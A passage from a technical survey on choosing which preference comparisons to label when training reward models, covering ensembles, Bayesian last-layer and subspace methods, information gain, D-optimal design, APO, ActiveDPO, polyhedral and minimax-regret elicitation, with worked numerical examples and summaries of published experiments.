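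Training an ensemble of full-sized reward models multiplies the compute needed by the number of members. It takes less compute to freeze the language model and train several small networks, called heads, on the features it computes. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. With that many features, a head of the size Dwaracherla and colleagues used, with two layers of 128 units, would have about 540,000 weights. Ten heads would together have less than a thousandth as many weights as the language model, and each output would pass through the language model only once. To keep the heads from converging on the same predictions, Dwaracherla and colleagues penalised each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. However, because the heads share the same frozen features, they can all be wrong together if those features miss something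 that people care about.

Dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random share of the network's units during training and again at prediction time, so each pass gives a slightly different prediction. The developer treats these predictions as if they came from different ensemble members.

Last-layer Bayesian methods hold every layer fixed except the last. Liu and colleagues explain that if this layer is linear, fitting the reward model becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. With 4,096 features, the covariance matrix of the layer's weights has about 17 million entries, which a computer can easily store. The variance of the estimated reward gap is xᵀΣx, where x is the difference in features and Σ is the covariance matrix. The developer can then draw as many plausible last layers as needed. Like frozen heads, this method ignores any uncertainty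 about the features.

A more recent approach comes from Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. It allows weights throughout the network to vary, but only along a limited number of directions:

1. The network trains on a small first batch, here eight labels, and the program saves its weights at 200 points along the way.
2. A standard matrix decomposition finds the main directions in which the weights moved. The experiments used 200 directions.
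3. A bell curve over positions along these directions represents the model uncertainty. Its covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries.
4. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use for tracking objects from noisy measurements, updates the curve. It shifts the average by K × (label − predicted probability), where K is larger in directions that are still uncertain.
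5. The program draws 100 networks from the curve and uses them to calculate information gain.

The filter doesn't have to revisit old labels. In Zhou and Biyik's main experiment, it took 12 minutes to select and learn from 60 comparisons, while a last-layer method that drew its samples by simulation took 780 minutes. An ensemble of five models took about five times as long as the filter. However, these other methods retrained on all the labels after every new one. A developer who buys 5,000 labels in ten batches would retrain only ten times, so the difference in speed would matter much less.

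### When the estimate is wrong

Overconfident ensemble members make some comparisons look more valuable than they are. If two members estimate the reward gap as −0.5 and 0.5, the calculated information gain is 0.044 bits. If they overfit the first batch and estimate the gap as −3 and 3, the calculated gain rises to 0.72 bits. The comparison then ranks much higher, although labeling it is no more useful than before.

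Members that wrongly agree may do more lasting damage. Suppose longer answers happened to win in the first batch, and every member now gives a long answer a 95% chance of beating a short one. If people are evenly split, a few labels would reveal the mistake. But the members all make the same prediction, so the information gain is zero and the rule doesn't select those comparisons. The simplest protection is to set aside part of every batch for random comparisons.

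The Kalman filter can fail in a similar way. Zhou and Biyik found that it was sensitive to all of its noise settings. When they assumed too much initial uncertainty and too little label noise, the model improved over the first few labels and then steadily got worse.

Ordinary calibration checks can miss these problems. Expected calibration error, for example, measures whether outputs with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. Zhou and Biyik report that their method had the lowest calibration error of the five they compared, on one task with three random seeds. But this check uses only the members' average prediction. Four members that all predict 0.5 get the same result as four that predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, although information gain is much higher for the second group.

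A better check is to predict several labels jointly. Suppose two people label the same comparison and both pick A. If every member of the ensemble gives A a probability of 0.5, the ensemble gives two A's a probability of 0.25. If half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the probability is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41. The joint losses are 1.39 and 0.89, although both ensembles have the same loss, 0.69, on a single label. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a joint loss to tune their reward models. After 40,000 labels, their ensemble and their single network did about equally well at predicting labels one at a time, but the ensemble did much better at predicting them jointly.

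### Information gain against disagreement in experiments

In theory, information gain is better than vote disagreement because it accounts for label noise, but experiments don't consistently favour it. Shin and colleagues compared the two rules on 16 simulated control tasks, such as steering a ball through a maze. They used each rule with an ensemble and with dropout, trained a policy on the resulting rewards, and repeated this with three random seeds. A score of 100 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did no better than random actions. The table shows averages of their published scores.

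| Source of uncertainty | Tasks | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | All 16 | 102.7 | 101.7 |
| Dropout | All 16 | 87.4 | 88.7 |
| Ensemble | Five most informative | 97.5 | 102.3 |
| Dropout | Five most informative | 71.9 | 69.4 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement works best. With ensembles, disagreement beat information gain on 10 of the 16 tasks, but if the two rules were equally good, disagreement would do at least that well about 23% of the time. Many of the tasks are also poor tests of a reward model, because a policy trained on a constant reward does nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Shin and colleagues singled out five tasks that don't have this problem. Information gain has the higher average on those five, mostly because of one task. The difference between ensembles and dropout is much larger than the difference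 between the two rules.

The simulated annotator in this study also preferred the behaviour with the higher true reward every time, so there was no label noise for information gain to account for.

Zhou and Biyik did include noise, with roughly 5% to 15% of labels favouring the worse behaviour. They compared five sources of uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks with 12 random seeds. In each run, they collected 60 labels from a pool of 150,000 comparisons and measured how well the reward model predicted 3,000 held-out labels. Information gain was the best selection rule overall, followed by disagreement, then entropy. The results fit the idea that information gain is more useful when labels are noisy, but the two studies also differ in what they measured, so noise may not be the explanation.

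When comparisons were chosen by information gain, the subspace method's average log-likelihood over the whole run was 0.05 higher than the ensemble's, 0.25 higher than dropout's and 0.21 higher than that of the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best weights. All three differences were statistically significant. Its 0.01 lead over the last-layer method could be chance. Much of the subspace method's advantage seems to come from learning better from each label, not from choosing better comparisons, since the comparisons it selected did not significantly beat random ones (p = 0.077).

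The size of the ensemble also mattered. The main experiment used five ensemble members but 100 samples for every other method. In a smaller test, increasing the ensemble from 5 members to 100 raised its final log-likelihood from −0.52 to −0.31. The subspace method scored −0.22 with 5 samples and −0.26 with 100. Always predicting 50% would score −0.69.

It's not clear how far these results apply to language models. The networks had two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say they don't know whether the method will work for very large reward models. None of the five methods predicted crowd-sourced human labels well, probably because the annotators had different preferences.

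### Questions that people can answer reliably

Some comparisons are hard to answer even for someone with clear preferences. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to move, when all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely to be the person's favourite. Asking the person whether 4.9 metres per second is better than 5.1 divides the possibilities exactly in half, but nobody can see the difference.

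Asking about 2 and 8 metres per second also divides the possibilities in half. Suppose the reward falls by one point for every metre per second away from the favourite speed. In the earlier question, the reward gap is at most 0.2, so the person answers wrongly about 45% of the time and the label provides 0.007 bits of information. When the choice is between 2 and 8, most people have a clear preference, and the label provides about 0.76 bits. Maximising information gain selects this easier question without a separate term for ease, because the calculation subtracts the label noise expected under each possible reward function.

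Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, an older rule that picks questions to eliminate as many reward functions as possible with each answer. Participants didn't know which rule had chosen which question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. But they saw no random questions, so their ratings are mainly evidence that information gain produces easier questions than volume removal does. In a separate test with simulated users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection.

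Annotators can also have the option of answering "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can notice:

P(A wins) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − δ)

The chance that B wins has the same form with A and B swapped, and the rest of the probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, labelers give this answer 46% of the time when A and B are exactly tied and 10% of the time when the gap is 3. Including the option reduced wrong answers in the simulations. An "about equal" answer also indicates that the gap is probably small, which a forced choice can't do.

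A developer can also subtract a penalty from the information gain, such as one for the time an annotator needs to read two long outputs. This favours comparisons that give more information per minute, but the developer has to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute.

However, questions can be too easy to be informative. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove that an observer can't identify how someone trades off competing goals if the right decision is always obvious. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfectly accurate test has cleared, so that decision reveals nothing about how the person weighs public health against individual freedom. A decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result gives some evidence of that trade-off. This doesn't mean that noisy labels are useful, because in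 the paper's basic model the person is uncertain whether the traveller is infected but always decides the same way given the same evidence.

The same limit applies to comparisons of text. If one answer is both more accurate and clearer than another, almost everyone will choose it and every ensemble member will predict that, so this easy question has no information gain. To learn how much accuracy people would give up for clarity, a developer has to show them one answer that is more accurate and another that is clearer. The first such questions can be easy, because the plausible reward functions still differ a lot. Later, the remaining reward functions differ only on close trade-offs, so the questions that separate them become harder and the labels noisier. At that stage, halving the error in the estimated trade-off takes roughly four times as many labels.

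## Choosing comparisons by statistical design

Long before model ensembles existed, statisticians designed experiments by calculating how precisely each possible set of measurements would determine the unknown quantities, then choosing the set that would determine them most precisely. For comparisons, the calculation needs only one reward model with a linear last layer, and a developer can do it before buying the labels.

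### The information in one comparison

A linear last layer gives output A the score r(A) = θᵀφ(A), where φ(A) is the list of features the network computes for A and θ is the list of weights. Let z be the difference in features, φ(A) − φ(B). The reward gap is then θᵀz, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A wins with probability p = σ(θᵀz). If y is 1 when the annotator picks A and 0 when they pick B, the log-likelihood of the label is

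y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to θ is (y − p)z. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where zzᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth feature differences. The Fisher information is this matrix without the minus sign:

Fisher information = p(1 − p)zzᵀ

Because the label y has dropped out, the developer can calculate how useful a comparison would be without knowing its label. The calculation requires an estimate of p, which comes from the current reward model.

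Information from independent labels adds up. If I is the total from all labels so far, I⁻¹ approximates the covariance matrix Σ of the last-layer Bayesian methods, so the variance of an estimated reward gap is approximately zᵀI⁻¹z.

### Near-ties or moderate gaps

Researchers disagree about how far apart in reward two compared responses should be. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, recommend a moderate difference, while Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from the idea that near-ties are the informative comparisons. A reward model with a single feature shows how both can be right.

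If every comparison has the same feature difference, the information per label varies only with p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a labeler prefers the first response. This product is 0.25 for a near-tie and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so 100 labels on near-ties give about as much information as 526 labels on the easier comparisons.

But with one feature and a fixed weight, the reward gap can only grow if the feature difference grows too, and the information contains the square of that difference. With a weight of 1:

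| Reward gap | p | p(1 − p) | Squared feature difference | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 1 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 4 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.076 | 5.76 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 9 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 25 | 0.166 |

The peak is where g × tanh(g/2) = 2, which gives a gap g of about 2.4 and a p of about 0.92. The peak is broad, and any gap between 1.8 and 3.1 gives at least about 90% of the maximum. A near-tie gives almost no information in this model, because the model has only one feature and treats outputs with the same value of it as identical.

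When the reward depends on several features, a near-tie can be very informative. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1. If one answer is one point clearer but half a point less accurate than another, their reward gap is zero even though the answers differ a lot. A label on this pair helps estimate the ratio of the two weights but not their overall scale, because doubling both would still leave a tie. The scale matters for training a policy but not for best-of-N selection, and the best gap for estimating it is again about 2.4.

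### D-optimal and G-optimal design

With thousands of features, the information is a large matrix, which the developer has to reduce to one number to rank candidate designs. D-optimal design maximises the matrix's determinant, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the estimated weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of the estimated reward gap over a stated set of comparisons, usually the pool.

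For a single extra label, the determinant grows by a factor of

1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀI⁻¹z

so the best next comparison under D-optimality has the largest product of label noise, p(1 − p), and variance of the estimated gap. Suppose earlier labels gave 20 units of information about the accuracy weight and 5 about the clarity weight, and the current estimates of the weights are 2 and 1:

| Accuracy difference | Clarity difference | Predicted gap | Variance of the gap | Growth of the determinant |
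|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.1% |

D-optimality and G-optimality both select the near-tie in the second row. A common shortcut for G-optimality, labeling the comparison with the largest variance, would instead select the one in the third row. Nearly everyone will give the same answer to that comparison, so labeling it only reduces its variance from 0.250 to 0.247. Labeling the near-tie reduces that same variance to 0.243, because both comparisons depend on the poorly known clarity weight.

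Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria give the same proportions of comparisons when all labels are equally noisy. The proportions can differ for Bradley–Terry labels, because the noise depends on the gap in reward between the two responses.

### Running the design on a language model

As in the last-layer Bayesian methods, the developer treats the features that enter the last layer as fixed:

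1. The reward model processes every output in the pool once, and the program saves its last-layer features and score.
2. Subtracting gives z and p for each comparison.
3. The program builds the information matrix from all earlier labels and adds a small constant along the diagonal.
4. It picks the comparison that increases the determinant most, adds that comparison's expected information to the matrix, and repeats until the batch is full.
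5. After the annotators answer, the developer retrains the model and recomputes the features, including those of the old comparisons.

The constant in step 3 is necessary because 500 labels cover at most 500 directions in a 4,096-dimensional feature space. Without the constant, the determinant would be zero whichever comparison the developer chose next.

Updating the matrix in step 4 makes the batch less likely to fill with near-duplicates. If p(1 − p) × zᵀI⁻¹z is 4 for some comparison, it falls to 0.8 once that comparison is in the batch. If it starts at 0.05, it barely changes, so the program may still select several similar comparisons in a direction that the model has already estimated precisely.

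Choosing the most informative comparison depends on estimating p accurately. In the one-feature case, a developer who thinks the weight is 1 will aim for a feature difference of 2.4. If the weight is really 2, the reward gap is 4.8 and the label provides only 42% as much information as the best comparison would. If the weight is really 0.5, the label provides 58% as much.

Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation that ranks all the candidates at once. Each candidate's score is p(1 − p) × zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the information from labeling every candidate. This takes one pass, but two identical comparisons get the same score, so the method may select both.

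Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using features from three language models with 2 to 8 billion weights. A small network with 64 units in each hidden layer turned the features into scores, so the information matrix was only 64 by 64. Each round had 20,000 candidate comparisons, and existing reward models provided the labels in place of annotators. They then measured how well each trained model ranked 500 outputs per prompt and how good its top choice was.

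D-optimal selection did best on both measures, with or without the information from earlier rounds, and its results varied less between the five random seeds. Entropy does not use z, so it can select two nearly identical outputs. Another rule, which maximised the determinant without the p(1 − p) factor, favours very different outputs even when everyone would agree on the winner. D-optimal selection also improved with smaller batches, down to 125 labels. Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so frequent batches added little computing time.

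### Comparing outputs for different prompts

Each of the 60,000 comparisons in the running example pairs two outputs for the same prompt. If annotators can also compare outputs for different prompts, the 40,000 outputs form about 800 million pairs. In most of Shen and colleagues' tests, allowing pairs across prompts improved the reward model for the same number of labels. D-optimal selection still did best, and selection by entropy improved the most.

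One possible reason is that two answers to the same question share much of their content, so their features are similar. Comparing answers across prompts allows pairs with larger feature differences, including near-ties with a large z.

Comparing outputs across prompts also provides information that the developer may not need. Liu and colleagues point out that labels can only identify weights that affect the reward gap between the compared outputs. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out when both outputs answer the same prompt, so its weight doesn't affect which answer best-of-N selects. With comparisons across prompts, part of the budget goes to estimating that weight.

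People may not be able to make these comparisons reliably. A simulated annotator only subtracts one score from another, but a person would have to decide whether a recipe answers its question better than a piece of tax advice answers a different one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes scores that people can compare across prompts, but their experiments don't test this assumption.

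### How random prompts can miss something important

Random selection has a weakness that a simple example makes clear. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a case with two outputs per prompt and two features. With 10,000 prompts, it looks like this:

- For 9,999 prompts, the feature difference between the better and the worse output is (1, 0).
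- For the remaining prompt, it is (−0.5, 0.87).
- The true weights make the reward gap 9.2 in both cases, so annotators almost never choose the worse output.

Labels on the common prompts inform only the first weight. If annotators always choose the better output and the developer limits the overall size of the weights, the fitted model puts all its weight on the first feature. It then gets the rare prompt badly wrong, predicting a gap of −9.2. This happens at least 98% of the time with 100 random labels, and at least 37% of the time even with 5,000.

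Das and colleagues measure failure on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss in reward is less than 0.001, so a developer checking accuracy on held-out labels would never notice. The example is a good reason to look beyond random prompts when a rare request could do real harm, but we can learn little from it about the average user.

Active Preference Optimization (APO) labels the comparison whose estimated gap has the largest variance. In this example, it would choose the rare prompt no later than the second label, because a first label on a common prompt leaves the other direction unexplored. APO's theoretical version includes the p(1 − p) factors of past labels in its matrix, but the practical version omits them to save computation.

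Das and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss in reward under APO shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. In the 2025 version, they add that no method can beat a rate of d/√T in a certain class of problems with d features. APO matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that grows when some gaps are large. With 5,000 labels, d/√T is about 0.9 for 64 features and 58 for 4,096 features, so developers can use the result to see how the error shrinks, but not to decide how many labels to buy.

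In an experiment on film reviews, with labels from a sentiment classifier, a reward model trained on the 5% of comparisons that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Das and colleagues also tested APO on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the policy trained with its selections beat the one trained with random selections 60 to 40. To show why careful selection matters, they built the training set for that test so that more than half of the comparisons had a true gap between −1 and 1. APO's advantage might be smaller on an ordinary pool.

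### Using gradients when there is no separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation has no linear reward layer, since it computes the reward from the policy's own log-probabilities. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the features with the gradient of the reward, which lists how much an output's reward would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. For a linear reward, the gradient with respect to θ is φ, so using gradients extends the feature-based method to non-linear rewards.

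The rule picks the comparison with the largest gradient difference relative to the directions that earlier choices cover, and it updates its matrix within each batch. Like the practical version of APO, it has no p(1 − p) factor.

A full gradient is as large as the language model, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added weights, 1% to 2% of the total, and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Using fewer numbers made the results worse, and using more didn't help. They also rescale every gradient to the same length so that the length of the text doesn't influence the choice. Rescaling helped on long answers to questions but made little difference on summaries. They give two conflicting explanations, one in which longer texts have smaller gradients and one in which longer texts have larger gradients.

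Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on three models with 2 to 7 billion weights, collecting 50 labels per round from 3,000 candidates. It produced outputs with higher average rewards than random selection, APO or an older rule that favours large predicted gaps. However, the same reward model labelled the training comparisons and scored the final outputs, so a policy that learned its quirks would also score well. On the largest model, the methods finished with similar rewards in one test, and Lin and colleagues expect smaller differences for larger models and very noisy labels.

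In another experiment, they fine-tuned one model on two different sets of examples, then trained each version on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that worked best for one version, measured by win rate, worked worst for the other. Comparisons chosen to suit one model may therefore work poorly when reused for its successor.

### Stopping once the winner is clear

D-optimal and G-optimal design are meant to make estimates precise, even where more precision no longer matters. If a reward gap is known to be between 1 and 5, the better output is already clear. Zhao and Jun therefore treat each comparison as a classification problem, in which the developer only needs to know whether the gap is positive or negative.

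Their method uses a confidence interval for each gap. Here are four comparisons with made-up numbers:

| Comparison | Estimated gap | Half-width of interval | Interval | Half-width ÷ gap | Half-width − gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 0.67 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 2.67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 1.6 | −2.6 to 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.6 |

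The last two columns ignore the sign of the gap. APO would choose comparison 1, which has the widest interval, and predictive entropy would choose comparison 3, which has the smallest gap. Both would waste a label, because neither comparison's interval includes zero.

Zhao and Jun's main design divides each comparison's interval width by the size of its gap and spreads the labels to make the largest ratio as small as possible. In the table, this concentrates labels on comparison 2. The ratio reflects how many labels a comparison needs, because interval widths shrink with the square root of the number of labels. If labels on other comparisons don't help, establishing the winner at a gap of 0.1 takes about 79 times as many labels as at a gap of 1.

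The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal batch to get a first estimate. In each later round, it halves the target width, chooses labels for the comparisons still in doubt, and drops those whose estimated gaps exceed the target. Finally, it collects one new label for each label collected in these rounds and fits the final model to the new labels, because the confidence intervals are valid only if earlier answers didn't influence which comparisons the final labels cover.

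The algorithm guarantees that, with a probability the developer chooses, the final model will predict the better output in every comparison in the pool. The main term in the number of labels it needs is the square of the best achievable ratio, multiplied by logarithms. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the number of labels for any method with the same guarantee. Leaving aside logarithms and constants, the main term is at most 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in that limit if no true gap exceeds 3, and at most 19 times if gaps go up to 5.

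This is a strong theoretical result, but it can't be used to set a budget. For a pool of 60,000 comparisons with 64 features and gaps up to 3, the formula puts the first batch alone at hundreds of millions of labels.

The greedy version is much more practical. It labels the comparison with the largest half-width minus gap, which is comparison 4 in the table. A negative value means the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d unrelated comparisons, where one has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. Labelling the comparison with the widest interval each time takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

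Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, using a linear reward layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-weight Gemma model. Unlike most of the experiments above, this one used recorded human labels. Averaged over 50 runs with batches of 50, the greedy rule was the most accurate on held-out comparisons. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while choosing the comparisons with the smallest estimated gap did poorly early but then improved quickly. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design slowed because it ignores the labels, although their formula for it uses the current estimate of θ, which depends on the labels.

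For best-of-8 selection, a different language model wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, each trained model picked one, and two large reward models judged the picks. Zhao and Jun report the greedy rule's lead as a percentage of what the other method gains over picking an answer at random. If random picks score 2.0, the other method 3.0 and the greedy rule 3.1, the lead is 10%. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at all three budgets with both judges. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero, so the choice between the two is less clear than the accuracy results suggest.

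The experiments on the ratio-based design used only artificial data, with 100 comparisons and at least 10,000 labels. The design identified more winners with confidence than the alternatives did, but it had about 100 or more labels per comparison, while reward-modelling datasets usually have one.

A method that aims to get every winner right also counts a wrong answer at a gap of 0.01 as much as one at a gap of 3, even though a user who gets the slightly worse output in the first case loses almost nothing. If the pool is full of near-ties, the method could spend most of the budget on comparisons that hardly matter.

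### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees hold only if the link function, the formula that turns gaps into probabilities, is correct. Suppose annotators click at random 10% of the time. At a true gap of 2.4, the better output wins 87.5% of the time instead of 91.7%, and a model that doesn't allow for random clicks estimates the gap as 1.95. At a true gap of 1, it estimates 0.89. The error is proportionally larger at the wider gap, so the moderate gaps that look best in theory are more sensitive to careless annotators than small gaps are.

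The guarantees also assume that one true reward function produced all the labels. This assumption fails when annotators disagree or their preferences are circular. APO's main guarantee and Zhao and Jun's also require the function to be linear in known, fixed features. If features are missing, the model can be confident in a wrong answer, as with frozen heads. Lin and colleagues' error bound allows non-linear rewards, but they derive it for very wide, fully connected networks and only argue that it carries over to language models.

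Finally, the labels have to be independent once the comparisons are chosen, but labels from the same annotator reflect the same habits. If ten annotators each label 500 comparisons, and any two errors by the same annotator have a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the average over all 5,000 labels is about six times what the formula for independent labels gives. A design that relies on that formula will treat comparisons as settled when they are still in doubt.

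## Choosing comparisons by constraints on the reward function

A family of methods older than statistical designs, mostly from market research and decision support, treats each label as a strict constraint on the reward function. If a person prefers A to B, these methods rule out every reward function that scores B higher, whereas statistical designs only treat those functions as less probable. They then choose the next comparison to rule out as many of the remaining functions as possible. This narrows the set very quickly when the answers are reliable, but one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward function.

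### How a label cuts the feasible set

Take a linear reward, r(A) = θᵀφ(A), with features φ and weights θ. A label that prefers A to B means

θᵀ(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

The weights that make the left side zero form a flat boundary, and the label restricts the weights to one side of it, called a half-space. The feasible set is the overlap of the half-spaces from all the labels so far. It is a polyhedron because its sides are flat.

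Doubling every weight doesn't change which output is preferred, so these constraints can determine only the ratios between weights. A common way to fix the scale is to require nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Suppose outputs have two features, accuracy with weight w and clarity with weight 1 − w. The feasible set for w is then the interval from 0 to 1. If output A scores 9 on accuracy and 1 on clarity, its reward is 1 + 8w. If B scores 6 on both, its reward is always 6. Someone who prefers B must have a w below 0.625, so this label removes 37.5% of the interval.

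### Polyhedral question design

In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester used such cuts to choose questions for consumers. Conjoint analysis is a set of market-research methods that estimate how much people value each feature of a product. They chose the questions mainly by two criteria.

The first is choice balance, which means choosing a comparison that cuts through the centre of the feasible set, so that both answers are about equally likely. If all the remaining weights are equally plausible, an even cut leaves half the set, while an 80-20 cut leaves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of it on average.

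The second is post-choice symmetry, which concerns the shape of what remains. Cutting a region 8 units long and 1 unit wide along its length leaves a strip 8 units long and half a unit wide. Cutting across it leaves a piece 4 units long and 1 unit wide. Both cuts halve the area, but only the second reduces the largest remaining uncertainty. The method therefore works as follows:

1. The program finds the centre and the longest axis of the feasible set.
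2. It finds the two points where this axis meets the boundary. Each point is a set of weights that the person might have.
3. For each point, it selects a product that suits those weights, so that the boundary between the two products cuts the set roughly in half.

A developer can't make a language model produce an output with exactly the right features, so they would have to search the pool for the comparison that comes closest to this cut.

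### Volume removal

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used a related rule, volume removal, to teach robots from comparisons. The rule can allow for noisy answers by reducing the weight of each reward function instead of deleting it. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, each function's weight is multiplied by the probability of the person's answer under that function. The rule selects the comparison whose less informative answer would remove the most weight.

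But Bıyık and colleagues found that the best comparison under this rule can be useless. If someone compares an output with an identical copy, every reward function gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Either answer then halves every function's weight, which removes half the total but leaves the relative weights unchanged. No comparison can score better, because the shares removed by the two possible answers always add up to 1, so they can't both exceed half.

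Excluding identical pairs doesn't stop volume removal from favoring near-ties. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, it ranks the pool in the same order as the predictive entropy of an ensemble, which has the same weakness. Selecting pairs by information gain avoids it.

### Cutting at the analytic centre

Finding the exact centre of a polyhedron with many sides is slow, so many methods use the analytic centre instead. This is the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. In the example, after someone prefers B to A, the boundaries are at 0, 0.625 and 1. The product w(1 − w)(0.625 − w) is largest at w = 0.25, a little below the interval's midpoint of 0.31, because it still includes the distance to the old boundary at 1.

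In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used this centre to learn what people want from a system that allocates donor hearts. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical outcomes on six measures, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. They could also answer "too close to call".

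For each of up to 30 comparisons, the program built two profiles that scored equally under the weights at the analytic centre and differed in the direction where the weights were least certain. This method can stall before it reaches the target precision, so a second phase took over when needed. The person ranked random samples from a fine grid of profiles, one comparison at a time, and the program used the rankings to discard profiles that could not be the best. Unlike the first phase, the second has a proven limit on the expected number of comparisons.

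The 26 participants who finished needed 40 comparisons on average, with a range of 17 to 74, to bring the learned weights within a distance of 0.05 of the true weights, with both scaled to length 1. In simulations without noise, random comparisons didn't reach the targets within 250 labels. Zilberstein and colleagues excluded people who gave up, which happened after about eight comparisons on average, so the results describe only people patient enough to finish.

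Each participant then answered ten random comparisons, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. Some of the misses were near-ties, and the figure rises to 91.2% if answers that contradict the learned weights by no more than 0.1 points count as correct. Weights within 0.05 of the truth would have scored 100% on this looser test if people had answered without error and had exactly linear preferences. The remaining 8.8% must therefore come from noise or from preferences that six weights can't represent, and in either case the guarantee of 0.05 precision no longer holds.

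### Learning enough to make one decision

Someone who only has to choose between a few options may not need precise weights. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, measure how much a choice could still cost, using three definitions:

- The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of y is the largest value of r(y) − r(x) for any reward function in the feasible set.
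- The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available option.
- The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any option has. The option that achieves it is the safest choice so far.

Add a third output, C, to the earlier example. It scores 1 on accuracy and 8 on clarity, so its reward is 8 − 7w. Before any labels, w can be anywhere from 0 to 1:

| Choice | Reward | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Maximum regret |
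|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 8w | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 8 − 7w | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

B is the safest choice, with a minimax regret of 3, and A is the option that could outperform B by the most. The current-solution strategy limits queries to these two options, so when queries compare whole outputs, the person compares B with A.

If the person prefers A, w is above 0.625 and A is best for every remaining weight, so one label is enough to choose A. If they prefer B, w is below 0.625 and the maximum regret of B falls to 2. That maximum now occurs against C, so the next question compares B with C. If the person prefers B again, w is at least 0.286 and B is best for every remaining weight.

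The developer stops when the minimax regret is acceptably small, or when another label would cost more than it could save. Someone willing to lose 2 points could have stopped after the first answer. Two answers in favour of B leave w between 0.286 and 0.625, about a third of the original interval, but the choice is the same for every value in that range. Narrowing w to an interval of width 0.01 would have taken seven comparisons, even if each one halved the interval exactly.

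Braziunas and Boutilier tested the strategy on simulated users choosing a rental car from about 61 billion possible configurations. The best versions reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. These versions also asked users to compare a few attributes of a car with a gamble, which is harder than choosing between two outcomes. Plain comparisons worked well for about the first ten questions and then fell behind.

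A low regret applies only to the options under consideration. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that would remain useful as the possible allocation policies changed, so they had to learn the whole function. They show that minimax regret can also learn the whole function if the options include every possible profile, but the regret then has to fall to 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 to guarantee weights within 0.05. A reward model is closer to their case. Choosing the best of eight answers to one prompt is a single decision, but the model has to make such decisions for thousands of prompts that no annotator has seen.

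### What one wrong answer does

Ten comparisons that each halve the feasible set leave 1/1024 of it. But if each answer is wrong with probability 0.27, as it is for a reward gap of 1, the chance that the true reward is still in the set after all ten is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%.

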